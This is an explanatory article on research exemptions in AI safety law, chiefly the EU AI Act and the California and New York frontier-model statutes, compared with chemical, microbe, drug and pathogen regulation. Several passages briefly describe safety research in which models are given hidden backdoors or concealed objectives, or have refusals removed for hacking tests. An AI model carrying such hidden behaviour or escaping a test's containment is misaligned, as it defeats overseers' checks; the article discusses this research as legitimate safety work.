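# Research Exemptions in AI Safety Regulation, and Whether Rules Should Follow Capability or Purpose

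## What is a research exemption?

A research exemption is a provision that frees research and development, or AI made for it, from some or all of a law's duties. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, sets the Act's scope and contains two such exemptions. The scientific-use exemption covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the development-phase exemption covers work done before a product reaches the market or goes into use. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either exemption. New York's law on the most powerful AI models has an exemption for universities. California's has no provision called a research exemption, but a clause in its definitions has some of the same effect.

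Legislators need some provision of this kind because people can use the same model in very different ways. A university group can study how it works, and a laboratory can use it to plan experiments. The company that trained it can use it to work on the company's own code or sell it to the public. The model's abilities are the same in each case, but the users, purposes and safeguards differ.

A legislature writing safety duties must choose which of these situations the duties cover. If they cover all of them, a student's experiment needs the same paperwork as a commercial launch, but if they cover only the sale, a company can use its strongest model in-house indefinitely without having to meet them. The European, Californian and New York laws each draw the line at a different point between these extremes.

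### Models, compute and release

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus the code that runs them. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. An AI system is a model plus the software that lets people use it, such as a chat window or a connection to a company's files.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That definition is hard to enforce, so legislators use something they can count, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

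Three thresholds come up again and again:

- Above 10^23 operations, a model that can generate language, or make images or video from text, probably counts as general-purpose in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
- Above 10^25, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the current text.
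- Above 10^26, a model is a "frontier model" under both California's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's RAISE Act. Both laws count later fine-tuning along with the original training run.

A cluster of machines doing 10^18 operations a second would reach 10^23 operations in a little over a day, 10^25 in about four months and 10^26 in just over three years. These totals measure computation, and they indicate capability only to the extent that more computation makes a more capable model.

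Release means making a model available to people outside the organisation that developed it. Statutes use their own terms for this, such as "deploy" in SB 53, which covers letting an outside party use a frontier model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The definition excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which is the Californian clause mentioned above. A company can therefore give its model to an outside tester without having "deployed" it.

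The EU uses two events instead of one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or general-purpose model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, to somebody else or for the provider's own use in the EU. The words "own use" suggest that a company can bring AI under the Act without having any outside customers, which causes problems discussed later.

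Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model within the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when the tool is not yet operational. An internally deployed model is already doing useful work, which Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes could be in human resources, legal or research, and could be temporary or permanent. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. More recently, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to hacking, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

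The version that staff use may also differ from the one customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which companies build to comply with any request and keep for internal research. Companies can also give internal models permissions that no customer's chatbot would have, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to start training runs. The internal version can therefore be riskier than the released product.

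### Four things people call "research"

People use the word "research" for at least four activities, and an argument for exempting one may be a poor argument for exempting another.

The most common kind of research in industry is building and testing AI before release. This includes training runs and tests of what an unfinished model can do and whether its safeguards hold. A recital in the EU AI Act (an explanatory passage in the preamble) calls this "product-oriented research, testing and development activity".

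Scientists also use AI as an instrument for studying other things, such as proteins or galaxies. Under the same recital, the Act does not cover AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but it does cover any other AI system a researcher uses. If an observatory builds a program purely to classify galaxies, and its astronomers use a commercial chatbot to help analyse the results, then on the recital's wording the Act covers the chatbot but not the program, even though both are used for the same study.

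AI companies openly want to automate AI research, using AI to build better AI. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that the company's model Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman of OpenAI set targets of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A model that writes training code all day is plausibly both an object of research and a tool in operation, which is why Kwon and Casper worry about exemptions with unclear boundaries between exempt research and operational internal use. A company could truthfully describe nearly everything its engineers do with a model as research.

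Finally, "research" can mean the work that universities do, in which case the exemption depends largely on the institution. The New York State Senate's 2025 text of the RAISE Act, since replaced, applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute to train such models. It exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. Probably few universities would have met the spending test anyway. MultiState reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* that the final law keeps an exemption for accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and that California has no equivalent. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026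 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These activities overlap. A university group that uses a company's model to design a better training method is doing academic work, using AI as an instrument and using AI to improve AI, all at once. A rule that exempts "research" without saying which kind leaves a regulator or court to decide.

### Three kinds of rule

Laws also differ in what triggers their duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, sorts the options by whether a rule applies to uses, models or the companies that develop them.

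A use-based rule imposes duties that depend on what people use the AI for. The EU, for example, bans inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, however powerful the software, except for medical and safety reasons. An employer who uses software to spot bored staff from their faces breaks this rule, but may be allowed to use similar software to detect a driver falling asleep.

A capability-based rule sets duties according to what a model can do, or a proxy such as training compute, regardless of how people use the model. The EU's 10^25 compute threshold works this way. A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities counts as a model "with systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties whether customers use the model for tax advice or poetry.

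An entity-based rule sets duties based on which organisation develops the AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, offer sample language that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. The duties can cover how such a company vets employees or guards its algorithms, and they still apply when a particular model is small.

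Actual statutes mix these approaches. SB 53 starts with a capability-based test, a compute threshold, and then reserves its heavier duties for developers that also meet an entity-based test, annual revenue above $500 million. New York copied this structure.

A research exemption is a use-based element, because it turns on what the AI, or the work being done with it, is for. It can go inside any of the three kinds of rule:

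- **In a use-based rule.** The EU's scientific-use exemption switches off the whole Act, including the emotion ban. A psychologist who builds an emotion reader solely for a scientific study is, on the plain wording, outside it.
- **In a capability-based rule.** The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The threshold counts arithmetic, but whether there is a "general-purpose AI model" to apply it to depends partly on purpose and timing.
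- **In an entity-based rule.** New York's 2025 text picked out developers largely by their spending, then excused universities for their academic research. "To the extent" did the important work there. A university selling access to a frontier model could not have used the exemption to cover the sales.

A research exemption makes a capability-based safety rule depend partly on purpose. If a legislature sets a pure capability threshold and then exempts research, somebody will have to decide what a model is for, which is the judgement a compute threshold was supposed to avoid. Dropping the exemption would keep the rule based only on capability, but the rule would then also regulate experiments.

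### Four cases

Four cases will serve as tests for everything that follows. They are hypothetical, though companies are already doing things close to the last two.

**Case A: a doctoral student trains a small model and publishes it.** The student uses a university cluster for a weekend, stays far below every compute threshold, and posts the weights online with a paper so that others can check the results. Few AI projects are closer to the traditional picture of research. But publishing the weights also releases the model. Anybody can download them, including a company that wants to put them in a product, and the student can't control how they are used.

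**Case B: a biologist uses a frontier model to design proteins.** The biologist has an ordinary paid subscription. The purpose is clearly scientific, but the developer built the model for general use and sells it to millions of people who are not scientists. A model that can design useful proteins may also be able to design harmful ones. SB 53 lists expert-level assistance in making a biological weapon as one route to catastrophic risk, and a model's ability to give that assistance doesn't depend on the current user's intentions.

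**Case C: a company uses its unreleased model to build the successor.** The model has finished training, but no customer has access to it, and perhaps none ever will. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and propose designs for the next model. They reasonably call this research. But the model is also in daily use with access to the company's own systems, and any fault in it could pass into whatever it helps build.

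**Case D: a company tests an unreleased model's hacking ability.** Testers give the model hacking tools and a target and see how far it gets. They may remove its usual refusals first. Without something like this test, it is hard to find out whether a model is dangerous in this way, so a law that discouraged it could make everyone less safe. But the testers are also deliberately asking a possibly dangerous model to do the dangerous thing, and if the barrier around the test fails, the model could reach the computers of people who never agreed to take part.

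## Why do lawmakers exempt research?

Lawmakers exempt research from safety laws for five main reasons. They want to protect the freedom of science, they think harm begins when a product reaches the public, they worry about the cost of compliance for small teams, they need researchers to find dangers and fixes, and they don't want to lose research to other countries. Each reason depends on an assumption that holds better for some of the four cases than for others. Regulators of chemicals, drugs and pathogens faced the same choice long before AI, and they mostly exempted research only within set limits.

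### Five reasons and what they assume

Under recital 25 of the EU AI Act, the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development. That freedom has constitutional backing in Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which provides that "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint" and also protects academic freedom. But the Charter lets legislators restrict the right where the restriction is proportionate and serves a real public interest. European scientists need permission for experiments on animals, for example.

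The argument from freedom assumes that a safety rule would stop somebody from pursuing a scientific question. Requiring a licence to train any model would stop the student in Case A. The argument is weaker in Case C, because a rule about who may give the unreleased model instructions, or which systems the model can reach, would leave the company free to investigate whatever it liked.

The view that harm begins with the product comes from European product-safety law, which generally starts to apply when somebody supplies a product. A faulty heater endangers more people once it is in the shops than it does on a designer's bench. The AI Act's development-phase exemption follows this pattern and rests on the assumption that an unfinished product stays where its makers put it. Critics dispute this assumption for powerful models, but it is reasonable for most small projects, at least until the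 researchers publish the weights.

Administrative burden is a more practical worry. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, argue that the Act's requirements fall hardest on small companies and small research centres, which often have no compliance staff. Approvals can also delay a project until its question is out of date. Their position paper does not quantify the burden, but it is plausible that small organisations are hit hardest, since a form takes about as long to fill in for a team of three as for a team of three hundred.

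But this reason applies only to small research teams, and the companies training frontier models are large. An exemption for small teams would address the cost more directly than one for research, which also frees the organisations best able to pay. A badly written exemption also creates new burdens. Bizzaro and Napolitano think this happened with the EU's data-protection law, whose special provisions for research were meant to give scientists flexibility but often gave small institutions more bureaucracy. They see a similar problem at the point where the AI Act's exemption ends. They argue that if a developer then had to check a trained model for compliance all the way back to its origin, the task would be practically impossible.

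Safety is also a reason to exempt research, because people who study dangerous AI behaviour sometimes have to create it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, lists several such experiments. In one, researchers built models with hidden "backdoors", which are bad behaviours triggered by a particular input, and then checked whether safety training removed them. In another, researchers gave a model a concealed objective so they could practise auditing it. A law requiring every model to behave safely before anybody ran it would ban both experiments, along with the hacking test in Case D.

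This is a good argument for exempting researchers from rules about how a model must behave, but it doesn't justify exempting them from rules about containment. If anything, a team that deliberately builds a deceptive model, or removes a capable model's refusals, needs a secure laboratory more than other teams do.

The last reason is competition between countries. One of the EU's treaty objectives is to strengthen its science and technology and become more competitive, and Pistillo cites this as a possible reason to read the scientific-use exemption broadly. Bizzaro and Napolitano warn that unclear boundaries may push research out of the EU's reach. Their most important assumption is that research would move, but they offer no evidence of how much would.

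A company that sells a model in the EU has to follow the EU's product rules wherever it trained the model, so it gains little by training elsewhere. If the EU regulated the training itself, the company could avoid the rules by training abroad and might never bring the model to Europe. Competition is therefore a stronger objection to duties on research than to duties on products. It applies mostly to companies with laboratories in several countries, and much less to doctoral students, who are unlikely to emigrate to avoid paperwork.

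The five reasons call for different exemptions. The cost argument supports an exemption for small teams, the freedom argument supports one for inquiry, and the safety argument supports one for tests that need a dangerous model. A statute that exempts "research" gives all of these to everyone, including companies to which only the competition argument really applies.

### Chemicals

The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, adopted in 2006, builds limits into its definition of research. *Article 3* defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or chemical research carried out under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. The *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017) from ECHA, the EU agency that runs the system, defines "controlled conditions" as procedures that limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as letting only qualified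 staff handle the substance and collecting the waste. It also explains that the one-tonne limit applies to each company or institution that makes or imports the substance, so a company can't multiply its allowance by opening more laboratories.

Nobody has to register a substance below one tonne a year, whatever its purpose. The research exemption frees scientists from two other sets of rules, which can apply at any quantity. Authorisation requires users of certain dangerous substances to get permission, and restriction bans or limits particular uses. A chemist can therefore experiment with a substance that a factory could not legally use.

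Some duties apply again as soon as the substance leaves the building. According to ECHA, a university that sends a sample of any size to another research institute is placing it on the market, so it has to classify the sample and, if it is hazardous, label and package it properly. If European AI law worked the same way, the student in Case A would have to attach a warning to a hazardous model when sharing it with even one colleague.

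Product research gets a separate exemption with different conditions. REACH defines this as scientific development in which a company uses a pilot plant or production trials to develop a process or test what a substance is good for. There is no limit on tonnage beyond what the research needs, but ECHA sets out a list of other conditions:

- The company must notify the agency, and its exemption from registration then lasts five years. It can ask for up to five more, or ten for medicines and for substances it never markets, if it can show a research programme that justifies them.
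- It may supply only the customers it has listed, and they may use the substance only for the research.
- None of the substance may reach the general public at any time, even inside another product.
- The company must collect whatever is left at the end.

The agency can add conditions to protect workers and the environment. Authorisation and restriction rules still apply unless the substance's entry exempts product research. A company that makes 11 tonnes a year and uses 2 for product research has to notify the agency of the 2 tonnes and register the substance on the basis of the other 9. It can't exempt production by calling it research, because it has told the agency how much it is using for research, who has it and when the exemption runs out.

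The US Toxic Substances Control Act makes companies notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before they manufacture a new chemical. Under EPA's *Exemption for research and development* (2024), a company can skip this notice if it makes the chemical solely for research and only in small quantities, which are not defined by a fixed tonnage. The company must also warn the people working with the chemical about any health risks it has reason to suspect, and a "technically qualified individual" must use the chemical or directly supervise its use.

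EPA's *Definitions applicable to this subpart* defines "small quantities" as no more than is reasonably necessary for the research, which leaves a lot to judgement. The company doesn't have to apply for the exemption, but according to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, it alone is responsible for proving that it qualifies. It can charge other researchers for the chemical but can't distribute it to consumers. With narrow exceptions, the company loses the exemption if anyone uses any amount of the chemical for another commercial purpose.

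### Microorganisms

The "reasonably necessary" test works for a chemical because the quantity doesn't grow, but it doesn't work for bacteria. Living microorganisms can reproduce, establish themselves outdoors and spread beyond the test site, so a researcher who releases a small quantity can't be sure it will stay small. EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology; Final Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1997) addresses this problem for microbes made by combining genes from different genera.

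The agency solved this by redefining the term. EPA's *Reporting Requirements and Review Processes for Microorganisms* (1997) defines "small quantities" of a microorganism as those that meet a set of containment conditions. The research must take place in a "structure", a building or vessel that surrounds the organism and has features designed to keep it in. A technically qualified individual must choose the controls, and the laboratory must keep records of its compliance. Researchers whose federal funding already binds them to the National Institutes of Health's safety guidelines are exempt from the duplicate paperwork.

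Researchers normally have to get EPA's approval for each outdoor test, however. The agency aims to review an application within 60 days, but the test can't start without approval even if the review takes longer. The agency made an exception for two well-studied soil bacteria, which researchers can test on up to 10 acres without this review if they meet conditions on the added genes and on containment. It hoped to write broader exceptions as it gained experience.

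One commenter accused EPA of a "wholesale removal" of an exemption that Congress had granted. EPA replied that Congress had exempted only small quantities and had told the agency to define them. Other commenters objected that the rules depended on whether research was commercial instead of how risky it was. The agency had no good answer to this, since the statute covers only activities with a commercial purpose. A university experiment falls under the rules if a company funds it directly, but may fall outside them if the money is an unrestricted gift. EPA acknowledged that the source of the money doesn't affect the risk.

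### Drugs

A drug company has a problem that resembles the one in Case D. It can't sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective, and it can't show that without giving the drug to people. American law solves this with an exemption that grows in stages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules in *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) let a company ship an unapproved drug for clinical trials once it has an application in effect. According to the FDA's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an application takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Tests in glassware or laboratory animals need no application if the company follows the shipping rules.

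Drug trials enroll more people as the evidence improves. A phase 1 trial generally has 20 to 80 participants, a phase 2 trial usually has no more than several hundred, and a phase 3 trial can have several thousand. How much information the FDA asks for depends on the phase, how new the drug is, how much it has been studied, and its known or suspected risks. So a familiar drug in a small trial needs less paperwork than a new one in a large trial.

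Other rules stop companies from using the exemption to bring a drug to market. The package must carry a warning that the law limits the drug to investigational use, and the company can't promote the drug as safe or effective for the purpose under study. The company can't sell the drug commercially, and it needs written permission to charge trial participants. It also may not "unduly prolong" a trial once the results appear good enough to support an application for approval. AI law has no obvious equivalent of that last rule, and one would matter in Case C, where a company could keep calling its model experimental for as long as it found the model useful.

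### Chemical weapons and pathogens

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as research. Chlorine for cleaning drinking water is legal, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army plans to release it over a town. Defining weapons by purpose lets the treaty cover chemicals that nobody has invented yet without banning ordinary industry.

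Its drafters did not rely on intentions alone. Even for a permitted purpose, the types and quantities of a chemical have to be consistent with that purpose, so a government with a warehouse of nerve agent can't defend itself by describing the contents as research samples. The treaty also lists the chemicals that worry its members most. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and VX, and sets hard limits on them:

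- A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- A laboratory making less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes has no duty to declare itself or accept inspection.
- Above 100 grams, a facility of this kind needs its government's approval, has to accept international inspection and can make at most 10 kilograms a year.

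The 100-gram allowance excludes protective work, such as making nerve agent to test gas masks. A military laboratory could use such work to hide weapons production, so the treaty requires it to report even small amounts.

American rules on "select agents" are based first on the organism. These agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Anyone who wants to keep one generally must register with the government, and each person with access must pass a federal security check. The laboratory needs plans for security, safety and emergencies. It must get approval before sending the agent to another laboratory, and it must report any theft, loss or release. Certain risky experiments, such as some that make a pathogen resistant to drugs, need separate approval in advance.

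There is no general exemption for research. Such an exemption would defeat the purpose of the rules, since research is the main reason anyone keeps these organisms. A university team working on an anthrax vaccine has to comply just as a company would. The exceptions depend mostly on the material and the amount, and cover some weakened strains and small amounts of toxins. Hospital laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample are also exempt if they report it and soon destroy it or pass it to a registered laboratory.

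In AI terms, the Convention is mainly a use-based rule with extra limits for the most dangerous substances, and the select-agent system is close to a capability-based rule. But under both, if a laboratory holds more than a small amount of something very dangerous, the government knows that the laboratory exists and what it has.

### How the limits compare

| Rule | Limit on quantity | Limit on exposure | Who has to know |
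|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, scientific research | Under 1 tonne a year per company | Controlled conditions | Nobody, if the substance stays in-house |
| REACH, product research | What the research needs | Listed customers, never the public | The chemicals agency |
| US chemicals | What the research reasonably needs | Qualified supervisor, no consumers | People handling the chemical |
| US microorganisms | Whatever stays contained | Enclosed structure | The EPA, for most outdoor tests |
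| US trial drugs | Typical trial sizes, rising by phase | No commercial distribution | The FDA, 30 days ahead |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | 1 tonne per country | Permitted purposes only | Inspectors, above 100 grams a year |
| US select agents | Small allowances for toxins | Vetted staff, security and safety plans | The federal government |
| EU AI Act exemptions | None | None before release, except for real-world tests | Nobody |

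Every rule in the table except the EU AI Act's combines the stated purpose with something an inspector can check, such as a weight, a locked building, a named supervisor or a form. Recital 25 of the Act asks researchers to follow recognised ethical and professional standards but doesn't name them. The difference is greatest for product research. Under REACH, a company running production trials has to notify the regulator and name its customers. The AI Act's exemption lets a company train and test a model of any size before release without telling anybody.

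### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most obvious difference is that software can be copied almost for free. When an exemption ends, a chemical company can collect its leftover stock, but the student in Case A can't get back a model that strangers have already downloaded. Limiting the number of copies would be pointless, because anyone can make as many as they want from one public copy.

Training compute is an imperfect substitute for tonnes because it measures the work that went into a model, which is more like the fuel a factory burned than the chemical in its store. A company can run the finished model on much less hardware than it took to train, and a thief would need to steal only the file. A compute limit on exempt research would also exclude some of the most useful work, because researchers often can't learn how a large model behaves by studying a small one.

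Pistillo uses REACH as a guide to what "scientific research" might mean in the AI Act and runs into the same difficulty. On that reading, scientific AI research would be small in scale, take place under controlled conditions and not aim at a product. The backdoor experiments would qualify, and work on making the company's chips run more efficiently would not. But a lot of pure science is done on a large scale. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, was not built to develop a product, and a paper announcing its discovery of the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors.

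Pistillo also points out that relying on purpose instead of scale doesn't solve the problem, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next commercial model whatever the researchers intended. Chemists can separate research from commercial use more easily, by keeping research and production batches on different shelves. The American rule that any other commercial use ends the exemption makes sense for chemicals because somebody can check where each batch went. An AI developer has one set of weights, which staff can test in the morning and use to write the company's software in the afternoon, and which customers may receive a month later.

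The microorganism rules fit AI better than the chemical ones because they were written for something that multiplies. They depend on whether the organism can get out of the building. An equivalent for AI would cover who can copy the weights and what the model can reach over a network. Under that rule, the student in Case A could train freely and would need to consider the law only before publishing. A regulator could exempt small models of a familiar type, as EPA did for the two soil bacteria, so that thousands of students didn't have to file applications for harmless work.

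A model is probably harder to contain than a microbe, though. A laboratory can sterilise a vessel of bacteria and be fairly sure they are dead, whereas a developer that deletes a leaked model deletes only its own copy. A useful model also needs connections to other software, each of which is a possible way out.

Supervision, notification, time limits and lists of approved users carry over to AI more easily, because none of them depends on a physical quantity. In Case C, a rule modelled on the EU's product-research exemption would require the company to tell a regulator that the model exists, name the teams using it and apply again after a fixed period. The regulator would not have to decide whether building a successor counts as research. The cost argument is weak here, because the few organisations that can train such a model can afford the paperwork.

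The select-agent approach is harder to copy because it needs a list of things already known to be dangerous. Scientists knew what anthrax does before anyone wrote the rules. A new model could go on a list only after tests like the one in Case D, so the list would not cover it during those tests. ECHA's approach to new chemicals could help. Under that approach, researchers should control exposure when they know the hazards and minimise it when they don't.

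## What does the EU AI Act exempt?

The Act's scientific-use exemption, in Article 2(6), covers particular AI systems and models, along with their output. Its development-phase exemption, in Article 2(8), covers activities such as training and testing. An observatory that uses its own galaxy classifier for ten years needs the scientific-use exemption, while a start-up building a product relies on the development-phase exemption until the product launches.

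*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) reports that the Commission did not review the effect on academic research when it proposed the Act in 2021. Legislators added both exemptions late, after critics complained that early drafts had none.

### AI made only for science

Article 2(6) exempts AI only if somebody "specifically developed" it for scientific research, it also goes into service for research, and research is its "sole purpose". Each of these conditions narrows the exemption.

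The phrase "specifically developed" is about where the AI came from. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university that buys a company's lung-cancer detector and uses it only for research. The exemption doesn't apply, because the company built the detector to diagnose patients. Identical software that the university wrote itself for the same study would be exempt.

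The first use of a system counts as "putting into service" only if it is for the system's "intended purpose". The provider specifies that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a research group largely sets its own. Wernick and Meding conclude that the exemption covers AI that a group uses in-house or hands directly to a research partner. The exemption doesn't mention placing AI on the market, which matters when researchers publish. The drafting is also loose, because Article 2(6) refers to both systems and models, but the definition of putting into service in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act covers only systems.

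"Sole purpose" is the hardest part to apply, because purposes change and it is difficult to prove what somebody originally intended. Meszaros and colleagues work through the combinations, which look like this for a medical tool:

| Developers built it for | They put it into service for | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Research | Yes |
| Research | Diagnosing patients | No |
| Diagnosing patients | Research | Unclear |
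| Diagnosing patients | Diagnosing patients | No |

Meszaros and colleagues give an example of an unclear case, in which a hospital team starts building a melanoma detector for patients, changes its mind halfway and finishes it purely for research. Read literally, the exemption doesn't apply, but they think this would be illogical. A team that changed course early would have a decent argument that it "developed" the finished tool for science.

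The opposite change, in which a research tool turns out to have commercial value, is more common. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether such a tool loses its exemption retroactively or can never be used outside the laboratory. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act suggests a more sensible answer. When product research leads to a release, the released system has to comply. The same rule could apply to scientific research, since there is no obvious reason to treat scientists more harshly than product developers. But some projects may have a purpose besides research from the start, because some public funders require a company partner and others require researchers to share findings with industry.

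The exemption is least certain for AI that the Act bans. Wernick and Meding expect it to be read more narrowly there than its plain wording suggests, because legislators put health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation when they wrote the bans. They also warn that researchers who study an existing banned product could be liable for using it, because it was built for a purpose other than research and the exemption doesn't cover it. A psychologist might therefore be legally safer building a new emotion recognition system than checking one that employers already use.

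Legislators dealt with this problem for one of the bans they added in 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. That ban leaves room for defences under national law, and the amending regulation lists red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and evaluation as examples of legitimate activity. The older bans have no equivalent.

### Company laboratories

The Act doesn't define "scientific research". According to Meszaros and colleagues, neither does EU law in general, including the research provisions of its data-protection and copyright laws. The lack of a definition matters far more for a company with a research division than for an observatory.

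Shortly before the Act entered into force, Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules* reported that the trade body EFPIA thought companies using AI to discover and develop drugs would probably be exempt. That is plausible for a model that a drug company builds for its own laboratory. Recital 25 does treat "product-oriented" research separately from science, but it is describing research on AI, and the drug company is using AI as a tool to develop a different product. The argument doesn't work for a general chatbot that the company's chemists use, since nobody developed the chatbot specifically for science.

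AI companies are in a more awkward position because they sell what they study. Wernick and Meding note that some commentators would let a unit such as Google Health use the scientific-use exemption in certain circumstances. Meszaros and colleagues base the decision on whether the activity is exclusively scientific, and treat the organisation's public or private status as only a clue. That is probably the right test, but it is hard for outsiders to apply. A company's researchers might train a model, publish a paper on what it shows about how models learn, and pass their findings to the product team. Most of the evidence about whether the purpose was science or product development would come from the company itself.

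Wernick and Meding think general-purpose models have research exceptions of their own, starting with one in the Act's definition of such models. Under recital 109, the duties on providers of general-purpose models do not extend to people who develop or use them for scientific research. This is broader than Article 2(6) because it doesn't require the model to be "specifically developed" for science. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and aren't binding, so a university that trained a large language model would have fairly weak protection under recital 109.

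### Work before release

The development-phase exemption covers "any research, testing or development activity" on AI before release, whatever its purpose, so a company can use it while building a product. Other EU law, including data protection law, still applies.

*In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (Finck, 2025) argues that this exemption may add little. The Act's structure supports that view, because most of its duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing AI on the market or putting it into service. Before then, it has few duties to be exempt from. The exemption may still matter for the bans, because several of them cover using a system as well as supplying it.

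The exemption also postpones compliance work more than it removes it. Once a high-risk system is released, its provider must have documents on design choices, training data and efforts to reduce bias. A company that kept no records during development can't easily produce them later. Wernick and Meding, citing Colonna (2023), therefore advise companies to start planning for compliance while they are still exempt.

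The cut-off is disputed. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use, so it is unclear whether a company that uses its unreleased model for daily work is still in the development phase.

The 2026 amendments, which left both exemptions unchanged, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Wernick and Meding report that the Commission's original proposal acknowledged a need for guidelines on the exemptions, mainly because of research on medical AI. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, describes a 2026 programme of guidance on high-risk AI and says stakeholders had asked for more detail on the research exemptions. Guidelines would show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation, and Wernick and Meding note that there is no case law yet.

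### Testing on real people

The development-phase exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check that the system complies. If the developer follows the Act's rules for such tests, the test doesn't count as a release. Meszaros and colleagues describe a hospital that tries out an AI system for six months with the authorities' approval and its patients' consent.

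Until 2026, those rules let a developer run a real-world test outside a regulatory sandbox (a testing programme that a regulator supervises) only for certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The amendments extended this option to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The wording of the exemption stayed the same, but medical developers who fall outside it now have another lawful way to test.

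They still need to know when they fall outside it. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a device in a hospital room that records conversations between doctors and patients and streams them to a developer's laboratory, where an AI makes predictions and the developer checks how good they are. Nobody at the hospital sees the predictions, so they can't affect anyone's treatment.

Meszaros and colleagues think that whether running a system silently counts as development depends on what the developer is testing. If the system is meant to help with diagnosis, a silent run may still test its intended purpose, which would require approval, informed consent and a time limit. If the developer is only checking the hardware, the data connection or how well the system handles noise, the work may be development.

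There is also a reasonable argument that a silent trial is not real-world testing, because a diagnostic tool is meant to inform a doctor and a silent one doesn't. If the hospital recorded the conversations and the developer ran the AI on them a week later, this would look like ordinary laboratory work, yet the patients would be in the same position. Their main interest is in who records them and why, which data-protection law covers in both cases. But the live trial does show whether the system works on a busy ward, which is the purpose of real-world testing, so a cautious developer would follow the testing rules.

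The definition also leaves open what happens when a test that was supposed to stay in the laboratory reaches outside computers by accident.

### Does publishing a model end the exemption?

Wernick and Meding's main complaint is that the Act's exemptions are too narrow for the way AI researchers work. The exemptions don't mention publication, even though NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, encourages authors to publish their code and models with their papers so that others can check the results.

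Suppose a university group studies bias by training a model to rank job applicants. It posts the model online, with a web page where anybody can try it. Wernick and Meding's argument then has three steps:

- A model with a user interface is an AI system, and AI for recruitment is high-risk.
- Making the system available for download or online use can count as placing it on the market, even if it is free.
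- The scientific-use exemption covers only putting AI into service, and the development-phase exemption ends at release, so neither applies any longer.

The group would then have a manufacturer's duties, including running a risk-management system for as long as the AI was in use, keeping records of its data and design decisions, and protecting it against cyberattacks. The maximum fine is €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for breaking a ban. Wernick and Meding admit that regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority. They worry more that university lawyers may tell researchers not to publish.

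They suggest that the bans could cover work like Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of face photographs. A set of photographs isn't an AI system, although the Act does ban using AI to build face databases by indiscriminate scraping. Their examples of possible general-purpose models are more convincing, and include BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers built and released openly.

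The Act exempts systems released under an open-source licence unless they are high-risk or banned. It exempts open-source general-purpose models from only some duties.

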